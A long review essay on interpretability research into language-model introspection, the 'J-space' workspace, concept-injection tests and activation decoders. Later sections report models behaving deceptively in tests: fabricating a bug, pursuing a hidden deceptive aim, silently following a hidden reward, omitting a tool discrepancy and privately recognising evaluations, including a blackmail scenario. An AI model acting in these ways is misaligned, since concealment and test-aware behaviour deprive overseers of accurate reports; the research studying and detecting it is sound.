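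Gurnee and colleagues see a division between automatic tasks and those that need flexible thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, which fits poorly with the trivia result. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy words from a passage, while most of the impaired ones required it to produce its own words. Task format could therefore explain part of the contrast, as it may for some patients with optic aphasia.

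In another deletion experiment, the model read sentences that implied something without naming it. For example, one suggested France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. After "France" was deleted from the early part of the J-space's range, the model could still name the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. Deleting "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say it in either case. This pattern held on average over 63 items, so the model seems to need a concept's late J-space form to name it, but not always the early one.

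Removing the early J-space contents made Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models describe their stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect on their descriptions of an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general, so the change does not show that the original self-descriptions were accurate.

### How close is this to a disconnection?

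The line-length experiment resembles disconnection anomia in that information controls the model's behaviour without reaching the patterns the model uses to report. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can guess an object's location more accurately than chance while saying they saw nothing.

But the model could state the line length as soon as someone asked, whereas further questions only led Geschwind and Kaplan's patient to invent more details. The model had a working route from the text to the report and used it when the task required. Similarly, a person who steps around a chair during a conversation may not think about the chair but can say where it was.

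The experiment also doesn't show whether the reported number comes from the count that controls the line breaks or whether the model works out the length again when it reads the question. Researchers could test this by changing the count outside the J-space and checking whether both the line breaks and the answer change. If only the line breaks change, the model has two separate counts, and its accurate answer doesn't report the count it used while writing.

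In the language experiment, the report was wrong because the researchers had replaced the information it was based on with false information. This is more like Johansson's choice-blindness experiment, in which he secretly switched the photographs, than like a disconnection, which leaves the speech area with no information about the object.

The swap also changed the author, the greeting and the currency, but routine use of the language survived. Someone with a disconnection can still put information they cannot name to new uses, such as drawing the object. A model that mistakes a Spanish passage for French would presumably fail an equivalent test. The main division in Sonnet 4.5 is therefore between routine tasks and tasks that need reporting or reasoning, while in disconnection anomia it is between speech and other responses.

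In the experiment closest to cutting a pathway, Gurnee and colleagues switched off attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They chose the 1% of heads in the middle layers that are best at carrying J-space contents. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads. But its success rate at naming a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower that rate.

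This looks like a loss of transmission that leaves most ordinary behaviour intact. To show that it is a disconnection, researchers would also have to demonstrate that the model could still use the inserted concept in some other way. Knowing which heads to switch off would also let them create a disconnection deliberately and use it to check any test for disconnection, as proposed earlier.

### Is the J-space a global workspace?

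Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results using global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems, including those that produce speech.

One test of this idea is whether many different processes can use the same J-space content. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Anthropic uses this example in its summary, but countries were by far the best case, with 42 successes in 48 attempts. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 attempts (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. These results are good evidence of the broad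 sharing that the theory requires for some concepts, but they don't establish it for others.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how neurons could form such a workspace. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They judge that the J-space makes information globally available, one of their two criteria for consciousness in a machine, and that it shows early signs of the other, self-monitoring. One of those signs is that the word "damn" tended to appear in the J-space after the researchers told the model not to think about something.

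They also list several differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated cells comparable to the long-range neurons they propose for the human workspace. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas information in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. They think the layers, and the feeding of the model's own text back in as input, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no hemispheres, but they wonder whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes conflict, as in a split-brain patient.

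Dehaene and Naccache at first thought 25 active concepts was high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. In a later experiment, the model read long lists of unrelated words. The J-space held only about six of them at a time, and only one or two at a single layer. When all the words were animals, the J-space soon filled with animal names, including some the model had not yet read. Many of the 25 vectors may therefore express a single idea.

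They also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change in brain activity when a person becomes aware of something. Gurnee and colleagues later fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The switch appeared both in the J-space and in the activations as a whole, but slightly sooner in the J-space. The result supports the idea that the model settles on one interpretation at around this depth, but does not show that entering the J-space causes it to do so.

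Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning, but argue that these may not form a workspace. A workspace would need shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what its contents affect. The model might instead use one mechanism to make concepts used in arithmetic available and another for those used in creative writing.

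Butlin and his colleagues find the evidence for such mechanisms suggestive but inconclusive. The attention heads that carry J-space contents, for example, scored well on average, but they could have done so while carrying only some of those contents faithfully. The lens selects vectors that have large effects, so their wide influence on the rest of the network is also weak evidence of a unified system. If they are right to be cautious, there may be no single boundary between what a model can and can't report, and researchers would have to test each kind of information separately.

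### What the lens misses, and a test on another model

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second lens, which also works for longer words, from a model's average activations just before it says a given word. They used it to swap the model's representation of Tchaikovsky for that of Beethoven in a question about a composer's nationality, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Concepts that take more than one token can therefore affect what a model says, so a concept's absence from the J-space isn't enough to show that the model can't report it.

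A readout is also just a list of words. One containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts. They describe the lens as an approximation to whatever workspace the model has. They don't know what brings a concept into the J-space, and can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, tried to reproduce some of the results with two junior researchers. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and averaged over 25 texts instead of a thousand. Nanda reports that swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. Telling the model to keep a concept in mind was moderately successful at bringing that concept into the J-space. The three researchers also reproduced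 the results for translation and recognising misspelled words.

The tests of hidden reasoning went less well. In two-step factual questions, swapping the hidden concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and that Qwen represents pairs such as France and Paris so similarly that changing one partly changes the other. The experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, which he thinks may be because his team made mistakes or used a weaker model.

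Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens gives partial access to it. He takes no strong position on whether this memory is a global workspace. His team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space when a sentence was ambiguous. English has no single token for that idea, so what researchers can find in the J-space depends partly on which ideas have a single token in the model's vocabulary.

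The replication covered reports of a concept the model had chosen, but Nanda does not describe repeating the language-swap or line-length experiments. The published figures for those two experiments come from testing Sonnet 4.5 on eight and eleven passages, respectively.

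## Does an accurate self-report show that the model has read its own state?

In the J-space experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a different sport after researchers swapped the one it had chosen for another in its activations, so its answer depended on those activations. Most self-reports come without such evidence. A model that describes itself correctly may have guessed from the text in its context, simulated itself by working through the task, or recalled a fact it learned in training. It may also have reacted to an anomaly without information about what was wrong. Each test of introspection excludes only some of these explanations.

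### What should count as introspection?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which rules out a model that infers it is fixated on bread by rereading its own output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before describing it.

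The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. The answer would be accurate, grounded and internal even if nothing in the model had registered a thought about love. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

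Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in the introspective sense. They conclude that accuracy alone can't settle the question, and that researchers need evidence about how the model produces its report.

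Some philosophers add that a subject must know the state as its own. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova appeals to immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who sees a bleeding arm in a mirror can be wrong about whose arm it is, but someone who feels pain can't be wrong about who feels it. Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because they describe themselves using text that could equally support a judgment about another system.

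Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, which current models lack. If so, they can't introspect, however well they do on tests. The argument about misidentification is easier to test, because researchers can ask a model about itself and about someone else and compare the answers.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1, using concept injection. He told each model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He obtained each concept's pattern as in the J-space experiments, then added it to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

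He counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false alarm rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5%.

The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not have identified injections by guessing from the input or recalling a fact about itself. Injecting the patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so the patterns did not simply make the model say "yes". Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not reporting injections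 just as an excuse to talk about the concept.

It is less clear that the model recognised the concepts it named. A pattern that makes "bread" more likely can make a model say "bread" without recognising the concept. Random patterns, which stand for no concept, had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 out of 100. The words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "water", seemed arbitrary.

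### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Both models reported injections much more often than they named the right concept. The ranges below show how the rates among coherent answers varied with the injection layer.

| Measurement | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
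|---|---|---|
| Injections reported | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Concepts named correctly | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

"Apple" may be a default answer. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives it with 97% probability but Llama with only 0.01%, so this doesn't explain Llama's guesses. When Lindsey injected nothing, "apple" was also one of the two concepts most often falsely reported by a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

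Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. Their timing results fit this conclusion. In Qwen, wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The injection continued throughout the answer, so it had time to push the model towards the right word.

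Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain all its reports at that layer.

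The researchers also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer. For injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen then mentioned the right concept much less often, but its detection rate changed little. Many of the correct names at those layers therefore seem to come from the continued injection. For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Those layers include the ones with the strongest evidence for introspection, where Qwen best distinguished itself from another model, so the evidence for content-agnostic detection is weakest there.

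### Separate routes to "yes" and to the name

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 27B that produce these answers. They found features in its later layers, which they call gates, that favour answering "no". An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say "yes".

When they reset 200 of these gates to their values without an injection, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately, by starting Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". With this opening, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time before they reset the gates and 46.2% afterwards. Gemma could therefore often name a concept even when it would have denied detecting anything.

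This is the reverse of detection without identification, and it supports the idea that detection and identification depend on different mechanisms. But completing the sentence is weak evidence of recognition. As Macar and colleagues point out, it isn't surprising that a model says "bread" after someone adds a pattern for bread to a late layer.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reduced this problem by ending the injection earlier. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked about it in a second exchange. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how the model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from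 0.8% to 39.9%.

The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. With the most informative of 24 combinations of prompts, a readout from near the end of the network carried 1.66 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. It favoured the right answer in 99.9% of trials when that was "programming" and in 89% when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". An alarm that signalled only that something was wrong would carry no information about which concept had been injected.

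Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. The model processed the first exchange with "programming" injected, so it may favour that word later. One could check this by asking it to pick any concept from the list. If it still picks "programming", its correct answers don't show that it recognised the injection.

### A gaslighting test

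None of these experiments shows whether the models detect interference with their activations specifically or just anything unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues injected nothing and instead added an instruction to the prompt: "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." They call this the gaslight condition.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reported real injections and gave few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But when they could choose only "injection" or "no intervention", they also frequently reported injections in the gaslight condition. When given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

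The models therefore can't reliably tell where the disturbance came from. This is strong evidence against the claim that their reports specifically track injections. But, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't evidence that the models lack access to their states, because a system could monitor a thought accurately without knowing what caused it. Similarly, a person may notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning.

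### Locating the injection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where an injection was instead of what it was about. They showed each model ten words and injected a concept at the position of one of them, or at none. The model had to give the position or answer "none", and the researchers used only its first token, so it could not draw on anything it had already written. With the positions numbered from 0 to 9 in order, the results were:

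| Measurement | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position after a concept injection | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Correct "none" without an injection | 97% | 70% | 93% |
| Right position after a random pattern of equal strength | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0% |

A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain these results, because the model has to choose among ten positions. But Llama's answers were less dependable than they appear in the table. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

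Zou and colleagues argue that the results with random patterns are evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough disturbance. But they had chosen, from a large vocabulary, the 300 concepts that each model located best, and they did not select the random patterns this way. The comparison shows that the models respond to some disturbances and not others of the same size, but not that they respond to the meaning of a concept.

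The researchers also injected the concepts very early, at the first layer in Llama and Gemma. Activations there still mostly reflect the word at that position, so the models may have been detecting what was in effect a garbled word. An unexpected word alone did not have the same effect. When the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name, the models located it at most 11% of the time.

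The researchers then traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. A group of 32 gate heads influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. To test which group decides the position, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word's position injected with the router heads' outputs from a run with a different position injected. The models reported the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

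Resetting the gate heads also made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still supplied a position. Researchers can therefore make a model less likely to report an injection while leaving information about it in the model. This could be a way to create an artificial disconnection, but researchers would also have to show that the model can use the position for something else.

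Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if a model's report of a change inside itself depends on that change internally and is more than a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the change as a change in its own processing. They therefore disagree partly about what "introspection" means, and more accurate answers from the model would not resolve that part of the disagreement.

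### Predicting oneself

Other tests do not change the model's activations. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second model did, so it had an advantage that the questions and records did not provide.

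That advantage could come from the model simulating itself. A person who is asked what they would say if someone wanted the capital of France can think "Paris" and report that, without observing how they remember it. Singh and colleagues note that a model could similarly run the computation it would use to answer and report the result. This would satisfy the condition of privileged access without requiring the model to represent its own processing.

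Siyuan Song and colleagues made a similar comparison without special training, testing whether what open models say about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matches the probabilities they assign to text. A model's statements matched its own probabilities somewhat better than other models' probabilities, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, report that similarity between models largely explained this advantage. Two models that learned nearly the same grammar can predict each other's judgments by considering the sentence, so Song's results don't rule out that the models were guessing from the input.

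### Reporting the weights behind a decision

A model can't guess its preferences from common sense if researchers choose them at random. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues used this idea to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of invented characters, without telling the models how much weight each character gave to each feature of the options. The weights the models later reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights they had actually used. That correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the reports were informative but far from exact.

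Atkinson and colleagues repeated the test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each character had five weights, p₁ to p₅, between −100 and 100. A product's score was

U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₅s₅,

where each s places a feature between its lowest value, 0, and its highest value, 1. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100, capacity a weight of 50 and everything else 0. A washing machine with a noise value of 0.2 and a capacity value of 0.4 scores −20 + 20 = 0. One with values of 0.6 and 0.8 scores −60 + 40 = −20, so the character prefers the first.

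The researchers trained the models only on such choices. They then used each model's choices to work out the weights it was using, and asked it to state those weights in a separate conversation, so it could not infer them from its earlier answers. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights.

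The improvement seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. In the later model, the parts added in training affected both choices and reports most at layer 38. In the earlier model, they affected reports most at layer 38 but choices most at layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report preferences only if it stores them early enough for its existing verbalization mechanisms to use. In support of this, the smaller Qwen3-14B reported its preference weights much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

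The early version of Qwen3-32B quite closely resembles a patient with disconnection anomia. It used the weights to choose and could name the features, but it could not state the weights accurately. Unlike a patient, however, it had not lost a working pathway, and more practice at choosing was enough to improve its reports.

Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed the right answers from the input, but it may have recalled them as facts. It may have learned that a character dislikes noise and used that fact both to choose and to answer the question. Atkinson and colleagues found that the same parts of the model contributed more to both choosing and reporting in versions that reported accurately. This supports a shared cause, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself making a decision. The preferences also belong to an invented character.

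### Does the model know whose state it is?

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, during 100 conversations with a simulated user. Where ratings and probes agreed reliably, the probe's reading of the model's activations before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. A reading taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%, but by then the activations may already have encoded the number it was about to write.

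The ratings were not specific to the feeling in question. A model's rating of a feeling followed the probe for that feeling more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and feeling. Picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. A model's rating of its own state was also nearly as closely associated with its rating of the user's state as with its rating of "the assistant", the model described in the third person.

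Altering the activations changed the ratings, so the models were not just recalling a fixed description of themselves. They may still have inferred their ratings from the general tone of the conversation. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not follow the right probe more closely.

These results support Zakharova's concern about misidentification, as do Qwen3-235B's claims that another model had received an injection. Another of Lindsey's experiments is evidence against the idea that models judge themselves only from text. He inserted "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional.

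The text was the same both times, so Opus 4.1 must have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say "bread". It also claimed responsibility for a word that someone else had written, much as Johansson's subjects defended faces they had not chosen. The model has some access to what it was about to say, but it can be wrong about whether an output was its own.

### Is detection without identification a partial disconnection?

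Detecting a concept without identifying it resembles what some split-brain patients can do. Pinto's patients could say that something had appeared on their left, and Volz argued that crude signals might carry its location but not its identity. By Geschwind's reasoning, the models' unrelated guesses would suggest that little information about the concept's identity reaches the answer. The list results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fit a partial disconnection better, because some patients can name things only when they know the possible answers.

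But detection also needs much less information than naming, as sorting did in the example of the sixteen objects. Detection takes at most 1 bit, while naming one of 821 equally likely concepts takes about 9.7. A single weak signal could therefore be enough for detection but not for naming, even if both relied on the same mechanism. The intervention on Gemma's gates is better evidence that the mechanisms differ, because it reduced detection far more than naming.

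The models' failures also differ from anomia. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept reached the model's words, as it fails to do in a patient with anomia, but the model did not acknowledge that it was there. This is closer to the case of TJ, who said she felt nothing in her left hand but could show where an experimenter had touched it.

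TJ had lost a pathway, but Claude may have learned to deny having thoughts, as developers often train models to do. Macar and colleagues tested the effect of this training on Gemma 3 27B by removing the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. Its rate of detecting injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Much of Gemma's apparent inability to detect injections may therefore be a learned habit of saying "no".

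## Can training or an outside decoder supply the missing report?

Gemma 3 27B reported far more injections after researchers removed its tendency to refuse, so changing a model can bring out reports it otherwise fails to give. Two broader remedies are to train a model to report its own states and to train a second system to translate the model's activations into words.

Correct answers would not always mean the gap had closed. Suppose an examiner starts to get the right names for objects in a patient's hidden left hand. A pathway may have opened, the patient may have learned which objects the examiner usually picks, or someone who can see the hand may be answering for him. In a language model, the clearest sign of an open pathway is a report that changes when the internal state changes but the input stays the same.

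### Training a model to describe its own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on their activations and inputs. In one task, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". A trained copy of the model had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another task, the copy had to predict what would happen to an answer if the researchers removed a hint from the question. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

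| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's answers | After replacing activations | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted that the hint would make a difference only 8.6% of the time, although the hint did in about half the cases. Training therefore greatly improved its reports about hints. But the trained copy may have worked out what it would answer without the hint, which doesn't require observing the hint's effect.

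Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to privileged access. Another of their experiments suggests that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. When they trained models to describe what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B respond to, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when they first trained a converter between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

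The trained copy was also describing the model as it had been before training. In the tasks about patterns and replaced activations, the researchers gave the copy the relevant vector as an extra input, so it did not have to find the vector in its own current state. This is closer to translation by a system that uses the same internal format, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

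### Asking a model which expert it used

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Jonas Geiping tried to keep the report tied to the model's current state. In most layers of his main test model, the mixture-of-experts model LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a router sends each token to four of 32 small networks called experts. Geiping trained the model to say which expert the router at a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word, a choice that never appears in the text.

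Training changes a model's routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true. A model trained on outdated answers could learn only to guess from the text. Geiping therefore read each correct answer from the model run he used for that training step.

The trained model named the right expert 70.5% of the time in ordinary conversation. Guessing would be right 3.1% of the time, and a table of the expert most often chosen for each word would be right 19.0% of the time. On questions where the table's answer was wrong, the model was still right 62.5% of the time, so it had learned more than the most common expert for each word.

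A stricter test used rounding differences. Processing a text alongside others instead of alone can slightly change the numbers in the network, which sometimes reverses the order of two nearly tied experts. The model usually named one of the two, but it could only guess which had come first. Because the text was the same and only the internal state differed, this is evidence against direct access to the router's decision. The model may instead have worked out which expert the router was likely to prefer. But near-ties are a harsh test, because reversing two almost equal experts probably leaves little for the model to detect. When Geiping altered the routing deliberately, the models remained above chance except when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

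The training worked less well for some other states. The model learned to estimate how uncertain its next-word prediction had been, with 53.8% accuracy against 21.8% for the table. It barely beat the table when asked what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert (8.4% against 5.6%) or at which layer its prediction had settled (42.1% against 40.2%).

The skill also did not become general self-knowledge. A version trained on questions about next-word predictions reported 20.6% of concept injections, up from zero, but it also reported an injection in 34.9% of trials without one. It had become more likely to say "yes", with no sign that it could distinguish trials with an injection from those without.

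The best evidence that training can open a pathway between stored information and reports comes from Atkinson and colleagues, whose Qwen3-32B learned to report preference weights without being trained on reports. Across 32 pairs of models, the parts used for choosing and for reporting overlapped by an average of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. Learning a separate description of the preferences would not by itself produce this overlap. A version of Google's Gemma 4 31B that reported accurately also stored the preferences in earlier layers, as Qwen had.

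### Training on what a model would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another kind of training, called counterfactual reflection training, which Anthropic's researchers tried on Claude Haiku 4.5. Using 10,000 task prompts, they let the model begin each task, stopped it at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" When the model wrote its reply, its prompt included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to give the same reply without the principles.

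During the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, the model played an agent that had fabricated a software bug and was asked to summarize its progress. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to raise a lawyer's fees. Another model scored the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (openly deceptive).

After training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more active in the J-space before the model began its answer. The researchers deleted the vectors for such words to test whether the improvement depended on them.

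| Average deception score | Fabricated bug | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethical words deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethical words deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bug, deleting those words shrank the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all the improvement depended on them. On the hidden aim, the deletion made the original model more deceptive too, and the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something else.

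This training changes what the model thinks about to match what it has learned to say. Supplying a missing report would require changing what the model says to match its internal state. The reflections were based on principles the model had been shown, and nobody checked them against its activations at the moment of interruption. The method may make a model more honest in general, but these tests don't show that it can report its earlier states any better.

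### Turning an activation into text and back

An outside decoder leaves the model as it is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two further copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record one activation, h, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the model.
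2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new vector, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − h̄‖².

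Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always producing h̄. Decoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries.

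The decoder can reveal information that a model uses but leaves out of its answer. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

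Researchers can also check a description by editing it. In another experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's description, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had identified something that affected the choice.

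Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests. They decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never said it was being tested. But in a blackmail scenario, the model mentioned being tested more often than the decoder detected it. The decoder missed it even at tokens next to the model's own statement, so a decoder's failure to detect something is poor evidence that the model has nothing to report.

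### Can a false description reconstruct an activation?

Much of what these decoders write is wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and for claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because these are more likely to be true.

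*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether a decoder needs true descriptions by training two decoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Measurement | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final reconstruction score (FVE) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
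| Accurate claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

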